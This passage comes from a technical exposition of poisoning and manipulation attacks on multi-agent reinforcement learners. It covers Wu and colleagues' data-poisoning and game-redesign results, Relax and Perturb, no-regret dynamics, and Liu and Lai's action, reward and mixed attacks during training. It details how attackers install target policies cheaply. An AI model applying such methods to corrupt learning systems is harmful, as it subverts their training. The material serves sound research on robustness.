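The attacker does not always need this coverage. Learners that average rewards may assign 0 to a joint action with no records. If Rock against Paper is missing, the attacker can still succeed by setting the reward for Rock against Rock slightly below 0 and the reward for the first player's alternatives lower still. But if Paper against Rock is missing too, the attack fails because the reward for Rock against Rock would have to be both below 0 and above 0.

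The learners' estimates must also be precise enough. If every reward interval has half-width ρ, Wu and colleagues prove that the attack is possible when the data have the required coverage and

$$\rho\;\le\;\frac{b-\iota}{4H}$$

The proof uses the simple attack, which makes each period of target play worth 0 on average. Allowing for errors in the rewards, the first player expects at least −Hρ from following the target throughout. If it deviates in the first period, it immediately loses b and can expect at most −b + Hρ. Following the target is therefore better by at least b − 2Hρ, and the same holds for the second player. The next state does not matter because the simple attack makes every state worth the same, apart from these errors.

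This calculation requires only that b − 2Hρ be at least ι, so ρ could be as large as (b − ι)/(2H), twice the stated limit. For a single stage with equal intervals, this looser limit is exact. The target's reward must lie between the rewards for the two players' deviations, which leaves a distance of at most b on each side. The dominance attack can set the two players' rewards separately, so it can make the target action's reward exceed those of its alternatives by 2b.

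In the five-record example, the confidence intervals from the dominance attack, with an error chance of 0.05, would have a half-width of about 4.6. This is larger than the whole range of rewards, so the attack works there only because the learners take each record at face value. For learners who use these intervals, the limit stated by Wu and colleagues requires 340 records of each of the five joint actions, and the looser limit requires 85. With 340, the smallest successful attack changes the rewards by a total of about 1,020, compared with 687 against learners who trust their averages and 1,360 for the simple attack.

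### How much cheaper it is than dominance

Wu and colleagues compare the two attacks on matching pennies. Each player shows heads or tails, and the first player wins if the coins match, while the second wins if they don't. The table gives the cost of each attack for different numbers of records:

| Records of each joint action | Cost of making the target the only Nash equilibrium | Cost of making it dominant |
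|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 2.06 |
| 10 | 9.09 | 18.31 |
| 100 | 99.47 | 198.38 |

The dominance attack costs about twice as much each time. One would expect these costs if the average reward were about 1 higher for a match than for a mismatch. For example, the first player might receive 0.5 for a match and −0.5 for a mismatch, with some random variation.

Suppose the target is for both players to show heads. The first player already has no reason to switch, but the second would rather switch to tails. To prevent this, the attacker must change the rewards by 1 + ι per record. The dominance attack must also stop the first player from switching to tails when the second shows tails, which requires a further change of 1 + ι.

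However, the dominance attack of Wu and colleagues changes each player's rewards separately and counts both. If the rewards had to remain zero-sum and the cost counted only the first player's, a single change could do both jobs:

| | Second shows heads | Second shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| First shows heads | 0.5 | −0.5, changed to 0.5 + ι |
| First shows tails | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Heads is now dominant for both players, and the attack requires a reward change of 1 + ι per record, the same as the Nash attack. So without random variation in the rewards, the difference in this example comes entirely from how the two attacks change and count rewards. It does not show that dominance requires larger changes.

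In rock-paper-scissors, making Rock dominant for both players requires changing the first player's rewards by a total of at least 4.02, compared with 2.02 for making it the only Nash equilibrium. These figures assume that the dataset has one record of each of the nine joint actions and that the rewards stay zero-sum. Dominance requires more change because Rock must also be the best choice when the other player doesn't choose Rock. For example, when the second player chooses Paper, Rock must do better than Scissors, which originally wins.

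A unique Nash equilibrium requires the attacker to satisfy fewer conditions than dominance does, and the gap grows with the number of actions. With ten actions per player, each stage game has 18 conditions for a unique Nash equilibrium and 180 for dominance.

### Why a mixed target is impossible under uncertainty

The attack still works when the learners' estimates are slightly off, because a strict equilibrium remains an equilibrium after small changes to the rewards. Even a tiny change to one reward can destroy a mixed equilibrium, because a player randomizes between two actions only if both earn exactly the same on average.

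In matching pennies, for example, the second player shows heads half the time because this makes the first player indifferent between heads and tails. If the learners overestimate the first player's reward for two heads as 0.6 instead of 0.5, the second player must show heads 47.6 per cent of the time to keep the first player indifferent. If each of the four rewards can be off by 0.1 in either direction, the second player's probability of showing heads can be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent.

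If each reward can vary even slightly, no mixed profile can therefore be the equilibrium of every game the learners might infer. Wu and colleagues conclude that an attacker generally can't install a mixed target against such learners. The learners may still end up near the target, as they do in matching pennies, and the range of possible outcomes shrinks as their estimates improve. A designer can install an exact mixed equilibrium if the players know the changed payoffs exactly, as in Wu and colleagues' later work on modifying Markov games.

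### More players and general-sum games

Wu and colleagues' uniqueness result covers only two-player zero-sum games. General-sum games and three-player zero-sum games can have several strict equilibria. Suppose a third person joins the altered prisoners' game, makes no choices and receives one unit for every year the prisoners serve. The three players' rewards now sum to zero, but the prisoners' incentives have not changed, so joint silence and joint confession are both still strict equilibria. The same construction turns any two-player general-sum game into a three-player zero-sum game with the same equilibria.

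For games with more players or general-sum rewards, Wu and colleagues fall back on dominance, which requires full coverage and can have exponential cost.

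## Changing a zero-sum game to install a mixed equilibrium and a chosen value

A designer who tells the players the exact new payoffs can install an exact mixed equilibrium, unlike an attacker who poisons their data. Wu and colleagues (2024) show which mixed profiles such a designer can make the only equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, and how to do so with close to the smallest possible change to the payoffs. The designer can also choose the game's value, which is the first player's average reward in equilibrium. As before, all tables show the first player's reward.

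### Why a designer may want players to randomize

A zero-sum game is unfair if its value is not zero, and a designer may want to make it fair without changing how people play. Another designer may want an equilibrium that people can easily follow, such as choosing every action equally often. If the actions are roads or advertising slots, a mixed equilibrium keeps all of them in use.

An attacker may want a mixed target because it is harder to notice. Most games have mixed equilibria, so players may become suspicious if a changed game has a pure one. The attacker may also want to shift the value to favour one player.

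Making actions dominant cannot achieve any of these targets, because a player with a strictly dominant action has no reason to randomize.

### When a mixed equilibrium is the only one

Let p and q be the probabilities that the target gives to the two players' actions. I and J are the sets of actions that each player uses with positive probability, R is the new table and v is its value. Wu and colleagues prove that the target is the only equilibrium exactly when two conditions hold. The first is that all the actions a player uses earn the same, and all the unused ones earn less:

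$$(Rq)_i=v\ \text{ for } i\in I,\qquad (Rq)_i<v\ \text{ for } i\notin I$$

$$(p^{\top}R)_j=v\ \text{ for } j\in J,\qquad (p^{\top}R)_j>v\ \text{ for } j\notin J$$

The last inequality is reversed because the second player wants to minimize the reward. If each player uses only one action, these conditions describe a strict Nash equilibrium.

For mixed targets, this condition is not enough. If every entry in a table is 0, two players who toss fair coins satisfy it, but so does every other way of using both actions. The second condition is that the following matrix is invertible:

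$$B=\begin{bmatrix}R_{IJ}&-\mathbf 1\\ \mathbf 1^{\top}&0\end{bmatrix}$$

Here $R_{IJ}$ is the part of the table in which both players choose actions they use, and B is $R_{IJ}$ bordered by a column of −1s and a row of 1s. Multiplying B by the column of q and v gives the equations that q must satisfy. They require that each of the first player's used actions earns v and that the second player's probabilities add up to 1. If B is invertible, these equations have only one solution. If each player uses two actions and $R_{IJ}$ has rows (a, b) and (c, d), B is invertible when a − b − c + d is not zero.

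To see why the two conditions rule out other equilibria, suppose (r, s) is also an equilibrium. In a zero-sum game the players can combine strategies from different equilibria, so (r, q) and (p, s) are also equilibria with value v. The strategy r cannot include an action outside I, because that action earns less than v against q and would bring r's average below v. For the same reason, s stays within J. Against s, no action of the first player can earn more than v, and no action in I can earn less, because p uses every action in I and would then average less than v. So s solves the same equations as q and must equal q. The same argument shows that r equals p.

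Conversely, if B is not invertible, one player can shift their probabilities slightly without changing the expected payoff of any action the opponent uses. If the shift is small enough, the opponent's unused actions remain worse, so there is a second equilibrium.

### Which targets are possible

Only square matrices are invertible, so both players must use the same number of actions. If one player mixed three actions and the other mixed two, the first would have two probabilities to choose freely but only one condition to meet, that the opponent's two actions have equal expected payoffs. Many mixtures would then do equally well.

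The value must also lie strictly between −b and b, the limits on the rewards. If the value were b, every entry in the used part of the table would have to be b, since none can be higher. If each player used two or more actions, that part of the table would be constant and B would not be invertible. If each player used only one action, the second player's alternatives would have to give the first player more than b, which the limits don't allow.

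These requirements are also sufficient. Wu and colleagues prove this with a table they call extended rock-paper-scissors, which works for any target with equal numbers of used actions. Suppose each player uses k actions, numbered from 0 to k − 1, with k at least 2. The entries are

$$E_{ij}=\begin{cases}-\dfrac{c}{p_iq_j}&\text{if both are used and } j=i+1 \bmod k\\[1.5ex] \dfrac{c}{p_iq_j}&\text{if both are used and } j=i+2 \bmod k\\[1.5ex] 1&\text{if only the first player's action is used}\\ -1&\text{if only the second player's action is used}\\ 0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

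The constant c is the smallest product $p_iq_j$ in the formula, which keeps every entry between −1 and 1. For a pure target, the used entry is 0.

With three or more used actions, each one loses to the next and beats the one after that. If both players should choose Rock half the time and Paper and Scissors a quarter of the time each, the table is

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
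| Paper | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Against the target mixture, Paper wins 0.5 half the time and loses 1 a quarter of the time, so it averages 0, as do Rock and Scissors. In general, the loss and the win in row i contribute $-c/p_i$ and $c/p_i$ to the average, so they cancel.

Changing q keeps these averages at 0 only if every used probability changes by the same percentage, but then the probabilities no longer add up to 1, so the target is the only equilibrium. To get any permitted value v, the designer multiplies the table by a small positive number and adds v to every entry.

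### Relax and Perturb

This construction ignores the original game, so it may change the payoffs far more than necessary. The cheapest table is difficult to find directly because the invertibility condition is not linear or even convex. The algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose, Relax and Perturb, drops this condition at first and restores it afterwards:

1. Find the table R′ with the lowest cost such that used actions earn exactly v, unused ones are worse by at least a margin ι, and v lies in the chosen range. All entries must stay at least λ inside the limits −b and b.
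2. Draw a random number ε between −λ and λ.
3. Announce the table R = R′ + εE, where E is the extended rock-paper-scissors table for the target.

The conditions in step 1 are linear, so this step is a linear program if the cost is the sum of the absolute changes.

Adding εE does not change the value or the ties between used actions, because every used action averages 0 in E. It also makes B invertible with probability 1, because the determinant of B is a polynomial in ε of degree k − 1, which is zero for at most k − 1 values of ε. The extra room λ keeps the final entries within the limits.

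The designer should set λ below ι, a condition that the published algorithm omits. An unused action of the first player averages −1 in E, so a negative ε raises that action's reward by |ε|, which could cancel the margin.

The classic version of two-finger Morra shows why the third step may be necessary. Each player shows one or two fingers and guesses how many the other will show. A player who alone guesses correctly wins the total number of fingers. The four actions are the combinations of fingers shown and guess:

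| | Show 1, guess 1 | Show 1, guess 2 | Show 2, guess 1 | Show 2, guess 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show 1, guess 1 | 0 | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| Show 1, guess 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Show 2, guess 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Show 2, guess 2 | 0 | −3 | 4 | 0 |

The original game is fair, with a value of 0, but its equilibria use only the two middle actions. For choosing all four actions equally often to be an equilibrium, every row and column must have the same total. The rows add up to −1, 1, −1 and 1, so the sizes of the changes must add up to at least 4. Wu and colleagues report a solution whose changes total 4, but the redesigned game has a value of −0.25, so it is no longer fair.

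A designer who also requires a value of 0 can still keep the total change to the table at 4, for example by changing every 2 and 4 to a 3 with the same sign. Every row and column then sums to 0. But if the second player chooses only the first and last actions, each with probability 1/2, all of the first player's actions still earn 0. So equal mixing is not the only equilibrium until the designer adds a small multiple of E.

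Restoring uniqueness adds very little to the cost of changing the game. When cost is the sum of absolute changes, Wu and colleagues prove that the final cost exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times the larger of ι and λ. In a test where each player had four actions and used two of them, the cost was more sensitive to λ than to ι, and it had settled by the time both margins had shrunk to 0.0001.

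### Two games checked by hand

In a simpler version of Morra, the players only show fingers. The first player wins the total if it is even, and the second wins it if it is odd. In equilibrium, both show one finger with probability 7/12, and the first player loses 1/12 per round on average. Wu and colleagues make the game fair without changing this equilibrium:

| | Second shows 1 | Second shows 2 |
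|---|---|---|
| First shows 1 | 2, changed to 2.04 | −3, changed to −2.86 |
| First shows 2 | −3, changed to −2.86 | 4 |

With these rounded figures, showing one finger earns an average of (7 × 2.04 − 5 × 2.86)/12, or about −0.002. Showing two earns (−7 × 2.86 + 5 × 4)/12, which is also about −0.002. With the exact entries, 100/49 and −20/7, both averages are 0. The bordered matrix is invertible because 2.04 + 2.86 + 2.86 + 4 is not zero.

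The changes add up to 16/49, or about 0.327. An obvious alternative, adding 1/12 to every entry, gives a slightly larger total of 0.333.

The second game adds Fire and Water to rock-paper-scissors. Fire beats the three original actions and loses to Water, which loses to all three. In equilibrium, the players choose Fire and Water a third of the time each and the others a ninth of the time each. To make all five equally likely, Wu and colleagues raise the stake between Fire and Water from 1 to 3:

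| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Fire | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Fire | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1, changed to −3 |
| Water | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1, changed to 3 | 0 |

The Fire row originally sums to 2 and the Water row to −2. After the change, every row and column sums to 0, so each action has an average payoff of 0 against an opponent who plays all actions with equal probability. The total absolute change to the payoffs is 4, the minimum needed to make the row sums equal.

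Rock-paper-scissors-Spock-lizard also has five actions and an equilibrium in which players choose each with equal probability. Switching to it would cost 8, but it uses only wins, losses and ties, whereas the lower-cost table contains a payoff of 3 that players would notice. If all entries must stay between −1 and 1, the stake between Fire and Water cannot rise, and 8 is the lowest possible cost.

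### Paying once or paying every round

These figures are one-time costs, which count every changed entry once. If only the entries that the players reach count, the average cost per round is

$$\sum_{i,j}p_iq_j\,\lvert R_{ij}-R^{\circ}_{ij}\rvert$$

For a pure target, this can be zero, as in the redesigned prisoner's dilemma. In another example, from Wu and colleagues, two companies bottle water from the same spring, and each chooses whether to pollute it. They share the market equally if both pollute or neither does. If only one pollutes, the first company takes the whole market because it has a filter. In equilibrium, each pollutes half the time.

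A government that wants neither company to pollute can reduce the first company's advantage from being the only polluter from 1 to −0.01. The change costs the government 1.01 if it pays once, and nothing if it pays per round, because neither company pollutes.

A mixed target avoids a cost per round only if the actions it uses already tie in the original game. Otherwise, the designer has to change entries that the players will keep reaching. In the five-action game, Fire meets Water in 2 of every 25 rounds on average, and each meeting costs 2. The average cost is therefore 0.16 per round, which adds up to 4 after 25 rounds, the same as the one-time cost.

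The new value also sets a minimum average payment per round, equal to the difference between that value and what the target would have earned in the original table. For the simpler version of Morra, this minimum is 1/12. Both ways of making the game fair meet it exactly, although their one-time costs differ.

### Markov games and larger tables

In a Markov game, the designer changes the rewards but not the transitions, and both uniqueness conditions must hold for the Q values in every stage game. A target can be installed exactly when the players use equal numbers of actions in each state and period, and the chosen range includes a value strictly between −Hb and Hb. To prove these conditions sufficient, Wu and colleagues give every reward table in every period the value v/H. All states in a period are then worth the same, so the players' actions do not affect their future rewards.

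The Markov version of Relax and Perturb solves for all the rewards together and then perturbs each table. If the value is unrestricted and the cost adds up over states and periods, Wu and colleagues suggest solving the tables one at a time, starting from the last period. This produces a valid game but may cost more than necessary. Suppose ten tables in the first period each have a tempting deviation that leads to the same second-period state, and removing each temptation separately costs 1. Lowering the value of that state by 1 might remove all ten at a total cost of 1, but a designer who has already set the second-period rewards would miss this.

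Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on random tables with up to 512 actions per player. For each size, they generated five tables and tried targets that used one action, half the actions or all of them. The largest tables have 262,144 entries, and a laptop solved them in roughly 10 seconds. The algorithm also solved random Markov games with ten states, two actions per player and up to 512 periods.

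### Average play and actual play

Players who solve the announced game will find the target. If they use no-regret learning instead, the frequencies of their actions over all rounds approach the target, but the probabilities they use in any given round may never converge.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, prove this for a family of algorithms called follow the regularized leader, which includes exponential weights. Each player keeps a running total of what every action would have earned, then picks the probabilities that maximize the expected total minus a penalty. The penalty is usually smaller when the probabilities are more even. In continuous time, if some equilibrium gives every action positive probability, play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, from almost every starting point.

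Matching pennies with exponential weights is an example. If x and y are the players' probabilities of showing heads, the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) never changes. Suppose the first player starts at 80 per cent and the second at 50. The product is then 0.04, but it is 0.0625 at the equilibrium, so the players never reach the equilibrium. They circle it, with each player's probability moving between 20 and 80 per cent.

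The general proof also shows that one quantity stays constant, which bounds the differences between the actions' running totals. It then shows that a set of starting points, measured by these differences, keeps the same volume during play, so the set cannot shrink to a point. A theorem of Poincaré shows that motion with both properties keeps returning to where it began. Each player's average regret still falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is elapsed time, so even very low regret does not mean that play has settled.

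If the target equilibrium gives some actions zero probability, the players gradually stop using them and cycle among the rest. They converge to the equilibrium only if it is unique and pure.

When play happens in separate rounds and the learning rate is fixed, the players can drift away from a mixed equilibrium. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) describes exponential weights moving towards strategies that give some actions almost no probability, even when the equilibrium uses every action. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that players using a randomized version of the algorithm spend almost all their time near such strategies.

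How much this matters depends on why the designer wanted a mixed target. A designer who wants a fair value needs only the average rewards to converge, which low regret guarantees. But if the aim is to keep every advertising slot in use, low regret may not be enough, because a player can neglect one slot for a long time and compensate by overusing it later.

The cost per round may also differ from the formula, which assumes that the players choose independently. In the altered five-action game, suppose both players always choose the same action, and each action comes up a fifth of the time. Neither player has any regret, and the cost is zero. If Fire were always paired with Water instead, while the other three actions were still paired with themselves, the players would still have no regret, but the cost would be 0.8 per round instead of the predicted 0.16.

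If a table only just satisfies the invertibility condition, learners' averages can also stay far from the chosen equilibrium until their regret is very low. Suppose the designer takes the fair version of classic Morra with every 2 and 4 changed to a 3, and adds 0.001 times E. Equal mixing is now the only equilibrium, but if both players split their play evenly between their first and last actions, neither could gain as much as 0.001 per round by deviating. The designer can avoid this at no extra cost by leaving the −2 and the 4 unchanged and instead lowering two of the zeros to −1, where the second action meets the third and where the fourth meets the first.

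### Learners that do settle

Some algorithms reach a mixed equilibrium in actual play. Optimistic methods give extra weight to the latest payoffs, on the assumption that the next ones will be similar. *Last-Iterate Convergence* (2018) shows that an optimistic version of exponential weights converges in zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium, a condition the designer's game satisfies. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization*, prove that the error shrinks exponentially under the same condition. Orabona (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*, shows that the method converges even without uniqueness, but gives no rate.

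Learning is harder for players with bandit feedback. According to *The Harder Path* (2026), the error in their average play can shrink as fast as $T^{-1/2}$, but no algorithm in which players learn separately can guarantee that actual play converges faster than $T^{-1/4}$. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 would take 10,000 rounds for average play and 100 million for actual play. Actual play converges slowly because the designer has to make the actions each player uses at the target earn the same reward. As one player approaches the target, the rewards for the other's actions become nearly equal and give that player little information to learn from.

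### Mixed targets in general-sum games

In a general-sum game, low regret does not guarantee that either average play or actual play approaches the target. *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) proves that under follow the regularized leader, a mixed equilibrium can never be both stable and attracting, for any number of players. Only strict equilibria can be both, and they are always pure. *Survival of the strictest* (2021) extends this result to players who have only partial information about their payoffs.

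The coin-toss equilibrium in the altered prisoners' table, for example, is unstable. If each prisoner becomes slightly more likely to stay silent, silence becomes the better choice for both, and they move further from the coin toss.

Wu and colleagues leave general-sum games to future work, and Han and colleagues cover them only for pure targets.

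## Attacking Markov game learners during training

Liu and Lai study an attacker who sits between the players and the environment during training. In each period, the attacker can replace any of the players' chosen actions before they reach the environment. The environment then produces rewards and a next state based on the actions it receives, and the attacker can change the rewards before passing them on. The players think the environment responded to the actions they chose.

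The game has n players and runs for K episodes of H periods, so T = KH, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let a be the action a player chose, ã the action the environment received, r the original reward and r̃ the reward the player saw. The attacker wants to keep two totals low:

$$\text{Loss}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[a^k_{i,h}\neq\pi^{\dagger}_{i,h}(s^k_h)\big]$$

$$\text{Cost}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbf 1\big[\tilde a^k_{i,h}\neq a^k_{i,h}\big]+\big|\tilde r^k_{i,h}-r^k_{i,h}\big|\Big)$$

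The loss counts the actions players chose, even if the attacker changed them before they reached the environment. Otherwise, an attacker could keep the loss low by overriding every wrong action, though the players might never learn the target. An attack is successful if its loss grows more slowly than T, and efficient if its cost does too.

Liu and Lai consider attackers with three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the whole game, a gray-box attacker knows only the target policy, and a black-box attacker knows neither. The black-box attacker has its own reward function, sees its reward after each period, and wants the players to follow whichever joint policy maximizes its total reward. Its loss is the difference between that maximum and the total it receives.

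Because these are online learners, the attacker must make the target the only Nash equilibrium of the altered game and also rule out every approximate coarse correlated equilibrium that avoids it. Approximate equilibria matter because learners stop short of an exact one. Suppose the attacker makes a prisoner's sentence 0.01 years shorter for silence than for confession, whatever the other prisoner does. Silence is then dominant, but two prisoners who always confess could each save only 0.01 years by switching, so learners accurate to within 0.01 years might keep confessing.

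### When changing only actions fails

Liu and Lai prove that some targets are out of reach for an attacker who can only override actions, even one who knows the whole game. Their example has one state and one period:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| First defects | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.1 |

The attacker wants both players to defect. By overriding actions, it can only substitute one entry of the reward table for another. Joint defection already has the lowest reward, 0.1, so the attacker cannot make any deviation worse than that. To make joint defection better than deviating by a margin ε, it must sometimes replace joint defection with a more rewarding pair of actions. Joint cooperation adds 0.9, so the attacker must make this replacement in at least ε/0.9 of the rounds in which both players defect. For a fixed ε, the number of replacements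 grows in proportion to T.

### When changing only rewards fails

An attacker who could report any reward would always succeed, for example by reporting −H for every non-target action. Such rewards would be easy to detect, so Liu and Lai require the altered average rewards to stay between 0 and 1. They give a two-period example in which an attacker who changes only rewards fails under this limit.

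The players begin in a start state and spend the second period in either a poor state or a rich one. In all three states, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0.5 if only one does. If both defect, each gets 0.2 in the start state, 0.1 in the poor state and 0.9 in the rich state. If both defect in the first period, they move to the poor state with probability 0.9. If at least one cooperates, they move to the rich state with probability 0.9. The attacker wants both players to defect in every state.

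If the attacker leaves the target's rewards alone, a player who follows the target expects

$$0.2+0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.38$$

A player who cooperates in the first period and defects in the second expects at least

$$0+0.1\times0.1+0.9\times0.9=0.82$$

The lowest reward the attacker can report for cooperating is 0. The deviation is still better by 0.44, so the attacker has to change the rewards players receive when they follow the target.

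Liu and Lai's proof shows that the attacker must either change a second-period target reward by more than 0.1 or raise the first-period target reward by at least 0.28. The fixed change that alters rewards least on average lowers the reward for joint defection in the rich state from 0.9 to 0.35, which makes following the target and deviating both worth 0.325. Players who follow the target reach the rich state in only one episode out of ten, so the average change is 0.055 per player per episode, but the total still grows in proportion to T.

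### Attacks that change over time

Both impossibility theorems cover only what Liu and Lai call Markov attacks, which respond to a given state, period and joint action the same way in every episode. In one-state games, Ma and colleagues' boundary design overcomes a similar obstacle with an incentive that shrinks over time.

A shrinking incentive also works in the action-only example. If d of the two players defect in round t, the attacker can replace their joint action, using joint cooperation with probability $w_t d/2$ and joint defection otherwise. Each player then receives $0.1+0.45\,w_t d$ on average, so defecting is better by $0.45\,w_t$ whatever the other player does. For players whose regret grows as √T even when rewards change, the attacker can set $w_t=t^{-1/4}$. The loss and the cost then both grow as $T^{3/4}$, as in the boundary design. An attacker who knows T in advance can get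 the same rates with a constant weight of $T^{-1/4}$. The theorem therefore depends on the margin ε staying fixed as T grows.

The reward-only example is different, because the attacker has to make up 0.44 just to reach a tie. Suppose that in episode t it raises a player's target reward by $x_t$ in the start state and $y_t$ in the poor state, and lowers it by $z_t$ in the rich state. Cooperating first and defecting afterwards is then better than the target by at least

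$$0.44-x_t-0.8\,y_t-0.8\,z_t$$

In an episode where both players follow the target, the attacker's expected cost for this player is

$$|x_t|+0.9\,|y_t|+0.1\,|z_t|\;\ge\;\tfrac18\,(x_t+0.8\,y_t+0.8\,z_t)$$

If the players almost always follow the target and have low regret, the average advantage of deviating cannot stay above zero. The expression in brackets must therefore average at least 0.44, and the cost at least 0.055 per player per episode. Changing the rewards between episodes does not help the attacker, because only their averages matter.

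As worded, the theorem rules out only attacks that stay the same across episodes, but attacks that vary between episodes also fail in its example. A shrinking incentive works only if the attacker can make the alternatives and the target equally good without having to intervene in every episode.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) turns this distinction into a test for a single learner in environments whose rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. The test leaves the rewards along the target's path unchanged and finds the largest margin by which the target can beat every alternative on that path. If the margin is positive, an attacker can install the target at sublinear cost against any no-regret learner. If it is negative, at least one standard algorithm resists every sublinear-cost attack.

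Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also classify a margin of exactly zero as resistant, but their argument for that case covers only a fixed set of altered rewards. The boundary design succeeds in one-state games with a margin of zero if the players' regret guarantee holds when rewards change over time.

The reward-only example also assumes that the attacker has no memory within an episode. An attacker with memory could withhold the rich state's reward only from a player who deviated in the first period, so it would change no rewards when both players followed the target. Players who compare whole policies by their total reward would learn to follow the target. A learner that keeps a single value for the rich state would average visits with and without the penalty, so it might not connect the penalty with the earlier deviation.

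### When one kind of change is enough

Overriding actions is enough if, in every state and period, some joint action is worse for every player than the target. Whenever somebody deviates, Liu and Lai's attacker replaces the joint action with either the target or this worse alternative. If k players chose their target actions, the target replaces the joint action with probability

$$\frac12+\frac{k}{2n}$$

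With two players, this probability is 1/2 if both deviate and 3/4 if one does. If both comply, the attacker does not change their actions. Each player who complies raises the probability of the better outcome by 1/4, whatever the other does. With n players, each adds 1/(2n), so a player's incentive to comply shrinks as the group grows.

Changing rewards is enough if the target's rewards are high compared with anything a player could gain later. Let Δ_R be the difference between the highest and lowest average rewards in the game. In each period h, every player's target reward must be at least

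$$\eta+(H-h)\,\Delta_R$$

for some positive margin η. The attacker takes this amount off the target reward and gives the remainder to any player who deviates. Players who comply while somebody else deviates still get their target reward. The term (H − h)Δ_R cancels the most that a deviation could gain in later periods, so the target action is better by at least η.

This condition is hard to meet in long games. With ten periods, a player's target reward in the first period must exceed nine times the full range of rewards. Since no reward exceeds 1, the range must be less than 1/9.

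### Changing both actions and rewards

A mixed attack doesn't require either condition, and the attacker needs to know nothing about the game except the target policy. If a player chooses the target action, the attacker leaves that player's action and reward unchanged. Otherwise, the attacker replaces the action with the target action and reports a reward of 0.

The environment then always receives the target joint action, so deviating doesn't affect which state comes next and only loses the player the reward that the target action would have earned. In the two-period example, cooperating in the start state defeated the reward-only attack because it led to a better future. Now a player who cooperates there gets 0 instead of 0.2 and still has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the poor state.

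The attacker doesn't have to estimate any rewards or transitions, because 0 is the lowest possible reward and the environment itself supplies the rewards for the target. The target only has to give every player a positive average reward in every state and period. Let $R_{\min}$ be the smallest of these rewards. Each deviation adds at least $R_{\min}$ to a player's regret, so if $\mathcal R(T)$ bounds each player's regret,

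$$\mathbb E[\text{Loss}]\;\le\;\frac{n\,\mathcal R(T)}{R_{\min}},\qquad \mathbb E[\text{Cost}]\;\le\;\frac{2n\,\mathcal R(T)}{R_{\min}}$$

The cost bound has a factor of 2 because, for each deviation, the attacker changes one action and shifts the reward by at most one unit. In the two-period example, $R_{\min}$ is 0.1, so the loss is at most 20 times one player's regret bound, and the cost is at most 40 times that bound.

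If a player's target reward is 0 in some state, the player loses nothing by deviating there. The attacker could then add a small reward bonus for complying and shrink it over time, as long as the players' regret guarantee still holds when rewards change.

Liu and Lai's bounds for the three attacks depend on the number of players in different ways:

| What the attacker changes | What it must know | Bound on loss | Bound on cost |
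|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | The whole game | 2n²𝓡(T)/Δ | 2n³𝓡(T)/Δ |
| Rewards | The whole game | n𝓡(T)/η | n²𝓡(T)/η |
| Both | The target policy | n𝓡(T)/R_min | 2n𝓡(T)/R_min |

Δ is the smallest amount, across players, by which the worse joint action falls short of the target. The single-method attacks have an extra factor of n in their cost because one deviation can lead the attacker to change every player's action or reward, while the mixed attack changes only the deviator's. Going from two players to ten raises the bound on the mixed attack's cost by a factor of 5, compared with 25 for the reward attack and 125 for the action attack.

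The action attack's bounds also require the smallest shortfall in each period to be at least the sum of the largest shortfalls in later periods. For games with more than one period, the published bounds seem to omit a factor of n. The proof bounds the sum of all the players' regrets, but its last step treats this sum as one player's regret.

### Finding a target while attacking

A black-box attacker must find a good target policy before installing one. Liu and Lai's attacker spends the first τ episodes exploring. It replaces the players' actions with those of the policy it wants to test and reports a reward of 1 to every player, whatever they chose. Meanwhile, it records its own rewards and the transitions, and uses them to compute upper and lower estimates of the reward it would get under each policy. It then picks the tested policy with the smallest gap between these estimates and begins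 the mixed attack.

Exploring for longer gives a better target but delays the attack. The loss from exploration scales as τ, and the loss from an imperfect target scales as K/√τ. Setting τ = $K^{2/3}$ balances the two, so the loss and the cost both grow as $K^{2/3}$. With 10 million episodes, the attacker explores for about 46,000.

Liu and Lai prove this for players who use V-learning, in which each player keeps a value for every state and period and runs a bandit algorithm there to choose actions. The black-box attacker loses the mixed attack's main advantage in large groups, because it has to learn about joint actions. Its error bound includes a factor equal to the square root of the number of joint actions. With two actions per player, this factor is 2 for two players and 32 for ten.

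### Experiments

Liu and Lai tested the three attacks on V-learning players in the two-period example for 10 million episodes. When the target was to defect everywhere, the mixed attack's loss and cost grew more slowly than the number of episodes, while those of the other two attacks grew in proportion to it. When the target was instead to cooperate in the start and poor states and defect in the rich state, all three attacks' loss and cost grew more slowly than the number of episodes.

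The second target meets the basic conditions for both single-method attacks, but not the extra condition that the action attack's bounds require. The worse joint action falls short of the target by 0.72 in the first period and by up to 0.9 in the second. The action attack therefore worked in a case its theorem does not cover.

Another experiment used three robots that collect empty cans over episodes of six periods. Each robot's battery is high or low, which gives eight states. In each period, each robot chooses between a cautious and an aggressive action. For a robot with a high battery, waiting earns 0.4. Searching earns 0.2 plus a share of 0.9 split equally among the robots that search, so each earns 0.5 if all three search. Searching drains the battery with probability 0.3 during the day and 0.7 at night.

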